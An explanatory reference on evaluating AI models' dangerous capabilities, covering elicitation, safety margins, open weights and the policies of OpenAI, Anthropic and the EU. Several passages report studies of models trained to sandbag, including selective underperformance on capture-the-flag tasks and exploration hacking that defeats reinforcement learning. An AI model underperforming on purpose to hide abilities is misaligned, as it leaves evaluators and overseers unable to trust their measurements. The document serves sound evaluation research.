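Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested elicitation on a larger model under conditions closer to a real evaluation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to underperform on certain tests, and a second team had to identify them. Two of the five models in the main exercise were sandbagging, and both were based on Llama-3.3-70B. One underperformed on many tests and the other only on capture-the-flag challenges.

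The testers fine-tuned each model on a single correct solution by a stronger model. This restored full performance in both sandbagging models on the task the example came from. But the testers ran out of time to set up this training for the capture-the-flag exercises, so the researchers established the result for the selective model only afterward. An evaluator with a real deadline could therefore miss an ability that training on one example would reveal.

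Prompting was unreliable. The testers tried sixteen system prompts, as well as worked examples, and many of these raised the scores of ordinary models as much as those of sandbagging models. A prompt's effect on one model was also a poor guide to its effect on another.

Training the models not to refuse requests did not help either. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests fell too. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, found that this kind of training could recover hidden abilities, but Taylor and colleagues note that such studies often used training examples much closer to the test tasks. The result weakens the assumption that a helpful-only model shows everything it can do, because training a model not to refuse may leave other kinds of underperformance in place.

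Examples from one test helped on another only when the model underperformed broadly. For the broad sandbagger, a single solved science question raised the capture-the-flag score by 17 points. For the selective sandbagger, an example from a reasoning test raised the score on that test by 7 points but did not change the capture-the-flag score. These results are less encouraging than the transfer between code and mathematics in the 2024 study, so evaluators should train on the dangerous task itself, or something very close to it, whenever they can.

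Training sometimes raised scores above the known ceiling. The password raised the selective model's capture-the-flag score by 13 points, while training on one example raised it by about 35. Some of the difference may be luck, since the testers trained for many rounds and kept the version that scored highest on the test. The training may also have taught the model something. It clearly did in tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

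Ordinary models also improved, by as much as 10 points on tests other than tic-tac-toe. This made it hard to tell which models were sandbagging, and the testers misclassified three of the five even after training them. An evaluator who wants an upper bound doesn't need to know whether a model was sandbagging, since the higher score after training counts either way.

### When training fails to recover an ability

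These experiments and Josh Clymer's essay for Redwood Research point to five situations in which training may leave an ability hidden. The evaluator's bound may still hold if third parties face the same obstacle, but often they don't face it or can get around it.

The evaluator may have too few good examples to train on. Unlocking password-locked models took between one and a few hundred, but experts' solutions to dangerous tasks are expensive, and the evaluator needs them for every task of concern. Clymer imagines randomly splitting ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one task and that task is in the test half, training on the other half may not help, as with the selective sandbagger.

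A shortage of examples holds back an amateur at least as much as an evaluator. It matters less to a state with records of its own past intrusions, or to any attacker with a single goal, who can put all their effort into examples of that task.

Elicitation is also harder when the people or models that supply the examples or grade the answers are weaker than the model being tested. Imitating them can limit the model to roughly their level, as happened with the examples from Llama-7B. Poor grading may teach the model to exploit the grader's mistakes. Clymer thinks this problem may become serious only when models are far better than people, because a person can spend a week checking or writing something that a model produces in five minutes.

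Reinforcement learning with a weak training signal also depends heavily on the starting model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Llama model improved in all three weak-signal settings only after further pre-training on relevant text and fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. Fine-tuning on final answers alone was not enough. An evaluator who skips this preparation could wrongly conclude from a failed training run that the model lacks the ability.

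Most outsiders have no better demonstrators than a good evaluation team, so weak demonstrators limit them too. The exceptions are groups with rarer expertise or the money to prepare the model properly. Attackers may also be able to grade some answers better, because they can try growing a pathogen to see whether the model's instructions work, which an evaluator can't do. Each attempt is slow and risky, however.

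A model's best strategy is sometimes one that no human would demonstrate. Clymer notes that AI agents working on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. Training an agent to imitate the experts might remove this habit and make the agent worse at the tasks. Taylor and colleagues warn that examples written by a different model could also disrupt the way a reasoning model works through a problem. Reinforcement learning lets the model find its own strategies, but there may be too many possible strategies to search.

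This does little to limit third parties, because they can skip the training and let the model work in its own way. An evaluator should therefore test both the original and the trained model and use the higher score.

Training may also fail to bring out abilities that a model acquires only in context, from what it reads and does during a task. Clymer's example is a future model that updates an internal memory as it works. It might learn effectively during a month-long task because it had learned to do so during tasks lasting a few days, even if no developer could train it directly on month-long tasks. If such a model underperformed on these longer tasks, the evaluator might have no practical way to correct this through training. Clymer presents no experiments to support this argument.

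The difficulty of training would not protect against someone who got the model's full performance by using it for a month. Evaluators could cover some of this risk by running equally long tests, but a user may have far more time after release than evaluators have before it.

The last problem is specific to reinforcement learning, which can reward a good strategy only if the model tries it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested models with known abilities and found that reinforcement learning could fail to recover those abilities, while fine-tuning on good examples quickly succeeded.

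Third parties who rely on reinforcement learning face this limit too, but a larger budget loosens it. Suppose a model uses the right strategy once in 100,000 attempts. A round of 640 attempts has about a 0.6% chance of including a success, whereas a round of 64,000 has about a 47% chance. A third party who already knows the strategy can skip the search by describing it in the prompt or training on an example. Clymer suggests that evaluators do the same by telling the model which strategies to try, but this works only for strategies that someone on the team has thought of.

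### How well the tests represent ordinary models

Researchers deliberately made all these test models underperform, and a model that underperforms for another reason may respond differently to training. Clymer argues that the results should be similar, because getting a model to try its best is a simple change, like removing refusals, and should take few examples whatever the original cause. Success on several very different test models would support this argument. Fine-tuning has worked on both password-locked and circuit-broken models, but steering worked on one kind and failed on the other, so the success of at least some methods depends on how the researchers hid the ability.

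Some password locks are also fragile. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the weak model's own answers, which should have taught them nothing useful, scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that almost any training can disturb such a lock. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that received it afterwards, which is still not much work for an evaluator.

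A more serious difference is that the researchers had usually trained the test models to do the task well before hiding the ability, which made good answers relatively easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that recovering a useful ability from an ordinary model, where it may be much less prominent, could take many more examples. They consider their results less informative about ordinary failures of elicitation than about deliberate underperformance. This leaves a large gap in the evidence for bounding what third parties can elicit, since a user can draw out abilities that an evaluator missed through poor elicitation, even if the model has never sandbagged.

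Roger suggests a test closer to the ordinary case. A model that is good at mathematics and at Welsh can probably do mathematics in Welsh, even if it has seen few examples of the combination. Researchers could train it to do badly only at mathematics in Welsh and then try to recover the ability. The model would have to put the skill together from its parts, as it might when devising a new cyberattack.

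These tests can only check abilities that someone has already observed. To measure how much a method recovered, researchers need the model's score with the password, and even that score may be too low, as the 35-point gain on capture-the-flag showed. If no known prompt or training method brings out an ability, nobody can build a locked model to test whether elicitation would find it.

The tests also cover only part of what a third party can do. Roger distinguishes getting a model to use the abilities it has from finding out how much people could improve it. The second task is much harder, because outsiders may give the model new tools, better instructions and further training, and an evaluator has to match the best of these. An evaluator could recover every hidden ability in a password-locked model and still not be able to build a scaffold as good as Naptime.

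## How the bound changes after release

A bound can be correct on the day a developer releases a model and wrong a year later, even though nobody has changed the model. The set S of schemes the evaluator tried is fixed when testing ends, but E(T), the set within a third party's reach, keeps growing. Write reach(T, t) for the highest score T can get t months after release. The evaluator's tests support, at best:

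reach(T, 0) ≤ best(S) + d

The developer needs the same inequality to hold for every t until people stop using the model.

New techniques are the most obvious reason for E(T) to grow. Once someone describes a better scaffold, as Google's researchers did with Naptime, anyone with the right access can build one like it. Falling prices also let more people use existing schemes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year, so a ceiling for someone with a fixed budget, like the user with $100 per task in the earlier example, may soon be too low. The price probably falls more slowly for any particular model, because the estimate includes savings from switching to newer, more efficient models.

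Third parties also gain access to other models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) and *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) show that people can cause harm by combining models that were each judged safe. A bound on one model therefore depends on what else T can use, which changes with every release.

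### Compute-equivalent gain

To allow for future techniques, an evaluator needs some idea of how much past ones have added. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected examples of post-training enhancements, meaning any technique that improves a model after its main training. Researchers had tested these on different benchmarks, and ten points on one benchmark may be worth much more than ten points on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to have the same benefit:

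1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the result of step 2.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, researchers had a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters write 100 solutions to each of a set of math word problems, and trained a second copy to pick the best. Together, the two copies did better than a fine-tuned version with 175 billion parameters, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain is more than 26. Many of the estimates are lower limits of this kind because Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running their own experiments.

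Most of the enhancements they studied had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
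| A scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | 80 times higher |
| A trained verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training on human demonstrations and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | 0.3% | Unchanged |

For a bound on third parties, the cost of improving a model matters as much as the gains, because far more people can afford to improve a model like GPT-4 than to train one. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. For a model of that size, that would be under $500,000, and sometimes under $5,000.

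A technique can have a large gain but improve performance only slightly. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds only one point to a benchmark score, a technique that adds three points has a gain of 1,000. The measure is also meaningless for tasks that a bare model could never do, such as those that require running code. Researchers may have tested their techniques on benchmarks where the gains were unusually large, and a gain measured on a small model may not carry over to a larger one.

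These figures show how much one generation of techniques added to one generation of models, and they are now mostly of historical interest. Step-by-step reasoning, tool use and training on human preferences have become standard, so an evaluator's score already includes their benefits.

### Newer estimates

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the same idea to a technique that appeared after that survey. OpenAI's o1, introduced in 2024, was the first widely known model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on a set of hard science questions. Across several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates of this multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

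In the Claude models, the training and the longer thinking time contributed about equally. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked. The estimates are rough, because Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from and had few scores to work with. Its benchmarks are also mostly questions with checkable answers, which suit reasoning models best.

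An evaluator who tested GPT-4o with every published technique in the spring of 2024 would have missed an unpublished one that improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. Few outsiders could have developed that technique, but once a developer has shown that a method works, others can imitate it on any model whose weights they have.

Evaluators can also estimate future gains from what a large community of developers has achieved. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed thousands of open models, most of them trained further after the original release. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceeded. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next.

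On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models above the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2%. Boundaries fitted to an earlier leaderboard also held for most of about 2,400 additional models from April 2024 to March 2026. The main exceptions were in competition mathematics, where the boundary kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable score for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics between the beginning and end of their data, and from 15% to 52% on a test that depends more on knowledge.

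The stable boundaries suggest that on some tasks, a margin based on recent experience can stay adequate for several months. But these boundaries exclude the best 2% of models, and a bound on misuse has to cover the best one. The increases for 13-billion-parameter models also include improvements in the original training, so they overstate how much anyone could have improved an old model. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new kind of training method could raise the boundary at any amount of compute.

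### From a gain to a safety margin

To calculate the safety margin d from a compute-equivalent gain, the evaluator needs to know how quickly the score rises with training compute.

Suppose a model scores 40 on a dangerous-capability test, the danger threshold is 60, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 12 points. An enhancement with a gain of G then adds:

12 × log₁₀(G) points

| Later enhancements | Combined gain | Points added | New score |
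|---|---|---|---|
| One with a gain of 5 | 5 | 8.4 | 48.4 |
| One with a gain of 20 | 20 | 15.6 | 55.6 |
| Two with gains of 20 that multiply | 400 | 31.2 | 71.2 |

A single 20-fold gain leaves the model below the threshold, but two take it well past. After the first, a second gain of only 2.3-fold would be enough, because a combined gain of about 46-fold closes the 20-point gap. The result also depends on the slope. If each tenfold increase in compute added 16 points instead of 12, a single 20-fold gain would add 20.8 points and cross the threshold.

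Gains from different techniques do not always multiply. Two techniques may correct the same mistakes, as two ways of choosing among many answers do, so the second adds little. One technique may help only with arithmetic and the other only with looking up facts, so that no single task benefits from both. A score also stops rising when the remaining tasks are beyond the model, whatever the technique.

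Estimated gains for Google's Minerva, a model fine-tuned on mathematical text, vary widely between tasks. On an easier benchmark, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of 5 from fine-tuning alone and 6 when the model also answered many times and submitted its most common answer. On a harder benchmark, adding this repeated answering raised the estimated gain from 67 to 2,400. These estimates assume that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. The same assumption gives a gain of over a million on another benchmark, which they find implausible.

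Results from AlphaCode, a model for programming contests, are easier to interpret. Its developers added six enhancements one after another to a version with a billion parameters. Together, the enhancements raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the six slightly lowered it when added.

Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns from combining enhancements, though few studies have measured the techniques both separately and together. In a later write-up for SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how quickly enhancements accumulate and concluded that they had too little data. Multiplying all the expected gains is usually cautious, but it does not give a strict ceiling, because some techniques work only in combination. For example, a scaffold that provides tools adds nothing to a model that can't use them, but may add a great deal after someone fine-tunes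 the model to do so.

### METR's measurement on GPT-4

METR ran the GPT-4 study described at the beginning partly to find out how large a safety margin should be. On the study's 195 tasks, the raw model scored 5%, rising to 30% after OpenAI's further training and 38% after METR's own work. OpenAI's training raised the score by about as much as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both ran in METR's best scaffold.

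An evaluator who tests a raw model needs a much larger margin than one who tests a model already trained to follow instructions and use tools. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically after competent training of this kind, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

METR's 8-point improvement was not statistically significant and would be a poor choice of margin. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 95% range for the improvement would run from about zero to 16 or 17 points. An evaluator who wants a cautious margin should start from the top of that range. That margin would still cover only the techniques that one team tried.

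METR gives reasons why its measurements might be too high or too low. It chose tasks that it expected to be neither too easy nor too hard for its agents, which may have exaggerated the improvements. But few of the tasks resembled dangerous activities. OpenAI had probably trained GPT-4 less for such activities, so outsiders would have more room to improve its performance on them.

The result may not apply to current systems. METR's agents stopped improving before 500,000 tokens per task, whereas some recent models still improve after tens of millions. Reasoning models, released later that year, also made better use of long attempts than anything METR tested. But developers now train their models much more heavily for agent tasks, which may have left fewer easy gains. In the gpt-oss study, none of the additional techniques for cybersecurity added more than four points. An evaluator can't tell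 from the GPT-4 figures which effect is larger for a new model.

In its example protocol for tests of autonomous capabilities, METR (2024) makes the margin depend on what the developer plans to do next. The evaluators measure a score, adjust it for the elicitation or extra training that the planned action makes possible, and compare the adjusted score with a threshold. For example, a developer has to allow for any fine-tuning outsiders might do if it plans to publish the weights, or for the extra compute if it plans to train a larger version.

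METR did not think it could defend a general rule for the size of the adjustment, and offered only what it called a very conservative bound. If a model's score corresponded to tasks that take a person less than an hour, then releasing it, or training a version with up to four times the compute, was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. This bound is little help for recent models. METR's later time horizons, which are defined differently, are nearly three hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 11 hours or more for GPT-5.6 Sol.

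### Testing again after release

Developers can avoid forecasting years of progress by repeating the evaluation at intervals. Each new test includes the techniques people have published since the last one, so the margin only has to cover progress made before the next test and while the developer acts on the results.

Suppose, in the example above, that new techniques give the model a gain of 5 every year, or 8.4 points. If the developer repeats the test every six months and needs two months to withdraw or restrict the model, the margin has to cover eight months, which is 5.6 points. The developer can keep offering the model until it scores about 54 on a test. If the developer publishes the weights and expects people to use them for five years, the margin has to be 42 points, so the model can score no more than 18 on release.

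This calculation assumes steady progress. A single discovery between two tests could add more than 5.6 points, as reasoning training might have done. Re-testing also assumes that evaluators keep up with outsiders, including those with secret methods, and that old test tasks are not in the training data. The developer has to be willing to withdraw a profitable product when the score is too high.

Evaluators may also notice late that a model has crossed a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, describe this delay mathematically. They place dangers on a single scale and assume that a test never reports a danger the system cannot reach, so the highest danger detected is always a lower bound. Let y be the true level, y* the threshold, and k the sensitivity of the tests, which is taken here to be the same at every level. The chance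 that the tests miss the crossing is:

exp(−k × (y − y*))

If k is 1, the tests have a 61% chance of missing a system that is half a unit past the threshold, a 37% chance at one unit and a 5% chance at three. The tests are therefore most likely to miss a crossing just after it happens. More sensitive tests detect a crossing sooner. If k is 2, the chance of a miss at one unit falls to 14%. On average, the estimated level is 1/k units too low, if we ignore the bottom of the scale.

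Bova and colleagues apply the model to successive AI systems, but it applies equally well to a single system that outsiders keep improving. They recommend dividing effort between tests just above the current level and tests for much more severe dangers, which limits the delay if capabilities jump. They also warn that competition between developers may leave too little money for testing or stop developers from acting on the results.

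### Why open weights are different

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts a model can respond to a bad result by monitoring use, setting rate limits, improving safeguards, cutting off individual users or discontinuing the model. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers who watch how customers use a model and can stop risky uses may need a smaller safety margin at the start.

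None of these measures works on a copy that someone has downloaded. The developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants the dangerous one can keep it. Re-testing an open model cannot restore a bound that has failed, but it can still help warn potential victims and help the developer decide about its next release.

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as having crossed a misuse threshold at a lower measured capability than a hosted one, which amounts to a larger margin for open models. Josh Clymer doubts that any team can stand in for the whole research community, which also supports a larger margin.

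People who can download a model may not be able to run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of open releases, mentions that the Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for one of its models. Few individuals have that many. This barrier can disappear when computing gets cheaper, a hosting company offers the model or someone publishes a smaller version. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released six smaller models together with its large reasoning model R1. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* therefore recommends separately recording when a developer announces a model, when it offers the model online, when it publishes the weights and when particular groups can run it.

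Delaying the release of a model's weights gives the developer time to reconsider. OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 to publish its largest version. A developer that first offers a model online can re-test it using techniques its customers discover, then decide whether to release the weights. But in this way the developer will not learn about techniques that require the weights, because customers cannot try those yet.

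### How far open models are behind

Keeping one model's weights private protects against misuse only until outsiders can download an equally capable model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates how long open models take to match closed ones at cyberattacks. AISI compared two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks.

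On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On the 32-step corporate attack described earlier, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

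The lag could be somewhat shorter than this, because AISI did not use special elicitation to improve the open models' performance. The longer figure is less certain, since AISI had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the corporate attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been among the leading models for cyberattacks.

The lag may also have grown again. AISI saw unusually large improvements in two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but cautioned that its results did not show whether open models would match them as quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot, performed significantly worse than the most recent closed models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*,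 Kimi K3 still outperformed GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

In the invented example with four schemes, an API user could reach 60% and a holder of the weights 80%. Suppose an equally capable open model appears six months after the closed one. The API user can then fine-tune it and reach 80%. The 60% bound on the closed model is still correct, but it no longer limits what that person can do. AISI's results suggest that, for cyberattacks, open models can catch up within half a year.

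The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at the corporate attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one Opus attempt would cover about 70 with DeepSeek, although each DeepSeek attempt would probably get less far.

One reason for the short lag is that developers need less and less compute to train a model of a given ability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level halves about every two months. The estimate is very uncertain and depends on the weight given to different levels of ability. It describes new models catching up with old ones, so an evaluator should not use it as the rate at which outsiders can improve a model they already have.

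### Stolen weights

A bound for a hosted model usually assumes that its weights stay secret, but the developer may not know if someone has stolen them. METR's protocol therefore sets a threshold for possessing a model's weights, separate from the thresholds for using or releasing it.

A developer can include theft in a probabilistic bound. Suppose the weights have a 5% chance of being stolen each year, and a thief could raise the model above the danger threshold. The chance of theft over three years is about 14%, so the developer can't claim a 95% chance that nobody will raise the model above the threshold in that time, however well the evaluators tested what ordinary customers could elicit. To make that claim, the developer would need better security or a margin large enough to cover what a thief could do.

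New techniques make a stolen model more capable over time, just as they do an open one. But its value to the thief also depends on how capable open models are. If open models catch up within 4 to 7 months, a stolen model soon offers little that the thief couldn't get legally. Theft therefore does the most damage when a closed model is far ahead of the open ones.

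## What company policies and regulators ask of evaluators

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a policy tying its precautions to what its models could do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them. These policies and laws influence how hard evaluators try to elicit a model's abilities, and what a developer does when evaluators cannot bound those abilities.

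The table compares two company policies and one regulatory code. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that it was still the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, in effect since July. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI. The table takes the code's elicitation rules from a summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

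| | OpenAI | Anthropic | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party | The adversary in OpenAI's account of each danger | From people with basic technical training to teams backed by leading states | People likely to misuse the model |
| Elicitation | Strongest settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, the best available scaffolds, and fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights | No specified methods | At least state-of-the-art methods that match the abilities of likely misusers |
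| Margin | No figure | No figure | "Appropriate", with an allowance for under-elicitation |
| Uncertain result | More testing or a judgement by OpenAI | A reasoned judgement in a published report | No release unless the developer finds the risk acceptable |

None of the three sets a numerical margin. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper leaves room for error in another way, by having evaluators look for models approaching a dangerous level of capability as well as those that have passed it.

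### OpenAI's lower bound

OpenAI tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. Each area has a High threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which also requires them during development. The assumed attacker changes with the threshold. In biology, the High threshold concerns novices making known weapons, while the Critical threshold includes experts developing new ones.

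OpenAI wants its evaluations to approximate everything the relevant attacker could extract from the model, which is close to a bounding adversary. The standard takes the attacker's access into account, so evaluators don't have to fine-tune a model that OpenAI will only host. If OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune the model or publishes its weights, that counts as a new deployment and may need a new assessment. The bound for a hosted model therefore depends on OpenAI's separate security measures against theft of the weights.

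Even after this effort, OpenAI treats a one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. It promises to follow these improvements and reassess its evaluations as needed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the whole point of such evaluations is to put an upper bound on capabilities. The objection is fair. OpenAI says it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments, but it gives no method for deciding how much to add to a score.

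OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. If a model scores below them, an internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has not reached High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation.

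Suppose the indicative threshold is 50% and a model scores 46%. The group could conclude that the model is below High, although a better scaffold might add ten points. If the real danger began at 50%, setting the indicative threshold at 35% would leave a 15-point margin. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI has left such a margin without knowing both numbers, and OpenAI did not disclose its biology and chemistry thresholds in the gpt-oss review.

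OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, goes a little further. It commits OpenAI to "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept a risk. It also explains that a model's failure on some tests can help rule out a dangerous level of ability, but that passing them does not necessarily mean the model has reached that level. Such tests are necessary proxies of the kind discussed earlier.

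The two OpenAI documents also define severe harm differently. The older one sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer one sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A bound showing that a model is too weak to cause the larger harm may not rule out the smaller one.

### How Anthropic's margin disappeared

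Anthropic used to specify both effort and margin. Its first policy mentioned spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous threshold. The buffer was measured in scale, so converting it to test points requires knowing how quickly scores rise as models scale. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 12 points, as in the previous section's example, a sixfold buffer equals about 9 points.

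In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had not fully met these standards. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the evaluators had not designed their tests to establish the sixfold buffer because they had no way to predict it confidently. Anthropic (2026), a page that collects the policy's revisions, still includes the company's view that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. The review offers little evidence for that view, since nobody can tell how much a missing technique would have improved the results without trying it.

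Anthropic then replaced the figures with general requirements. Evaluators had to match the effort expected of potential attackers and estimate informally how further research would affect the model's scores. The first requirement is roughly the dominance condition. Anthropic said it made the change because specific methods go out of date and the science was too immature to support a precise buffer. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the dangerous thresholds.

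Version 3, from February 2026, rewrote the policy again. Its main text has no standard for elicitation, and Anthropic says it cannot yet give much advance detail about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that particular people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The people depend on the danger:

- For known chemical and biological weapons, they are individuals and fairly small teams.
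- For new weapons of this kind, they include well-resourced teams. Anthropic's example has millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from top programmes.
- For models that can automate the work of whole research teams, they include leading states and malicious employees.

The argument has to cover theft of the weights as well as ordinary use. The list is demanding, and an evaluator would need very different teams to stand in for the people on it. But these are Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them if its competitors do not.

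Anthropic does promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its evaluations, its safeguards and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk is justified. This lets evaluators adopt a new technique without waiting for a policy revision, but it also leaves outsiders with no agreed standard for how much elicitation is enough, so they can only judge the effort afterwards. GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, and that the effect of the change depends on how Anthropic carries it out.

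One of Anthropic's goals is much closer to a measurable standard. The company wants its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than the combined participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic could check this by counting the jailbreaks that outsiders found and its team missed. The goal concerns safeguards, but a developer could run the same contest for elicitation, with outsiders trying to beat the evaluators' best score.

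### The European code

The European rules for general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can follow the code or show in some other way that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models.

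According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code's appendix, evaluators must minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their methods must match what likely misusers could do and the setting in which people will use the model. Examples include prompts, tools, scaffolds, extra computation and fine-tuning, which are nearly all the methods covered in this reference. The required standard is "state of the art", which changes as the field advances, so methods that were enough in 2025 may fall short a year later.

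The code is more specific than either company about the margin's purpose. The margin must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, under-elicitation, and the possibility that people get around the safeguards. The European Commission also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which is the kind of evidence a probabilistic bound needs.

However, the code requires only that the margin be appropriate to the risk. METR's (2025) template for developers who want to comply also calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and appropriate safety margins. So two developers could test equally dangerous models, one adding a margin of 5 points and the other 25, and both claim to comply. The EU's AI Office, which receives their reports, would have to decide whether 5 points was enough.

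In its report, a developer has to describe how it elicited the model, justify its safety margin, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also has to compare the risk from the model with its safeguards in place to the risk from a fully elicited model. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

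Five samples will usually reveal a common problem but often miss a rarer one. If half of runs failed for a spurious reason, five random transcripts would have a 97% chance of including at least one of those failures. If a tenth did, the chance would be 41%. The AI Office can ask for more samples and probably should in most cases, because correcting a fault that affects a tenth of runs could raise the score by up to ten points.

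The developer may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold the model back, restrict it or add safeguards, and then repeat the assessment. The same applies if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, which matters because third parties keep finding better elicitation techniques after release.

The code's security rules also exempt any model that is less capable than a model anyone can download. This makes sense if the downloadable model is better at everything relevant, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing the closed one. But showing that one model is less capable than another requires eliciting both well. If the evaluator under-elicits the closed model, the developer may wrongly conclude that the model is not worth protecting.

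### What outside evaluators need

A developer that wants to release a model benefits from low scores on dangerous tasks, so outside evaluators provide a useful check, but only if they have enough access. METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and said in statements from 2024 and 2025 that it could not establish robust bounds on what these models could do.

Access comes in roughly three degrees, and each allows more of the methods described earlier:

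| Access | What the evaluator can use | What the evaluator can try |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's inputs and outputs, with little other information | Prompts, scaffolds and repeated attempts |
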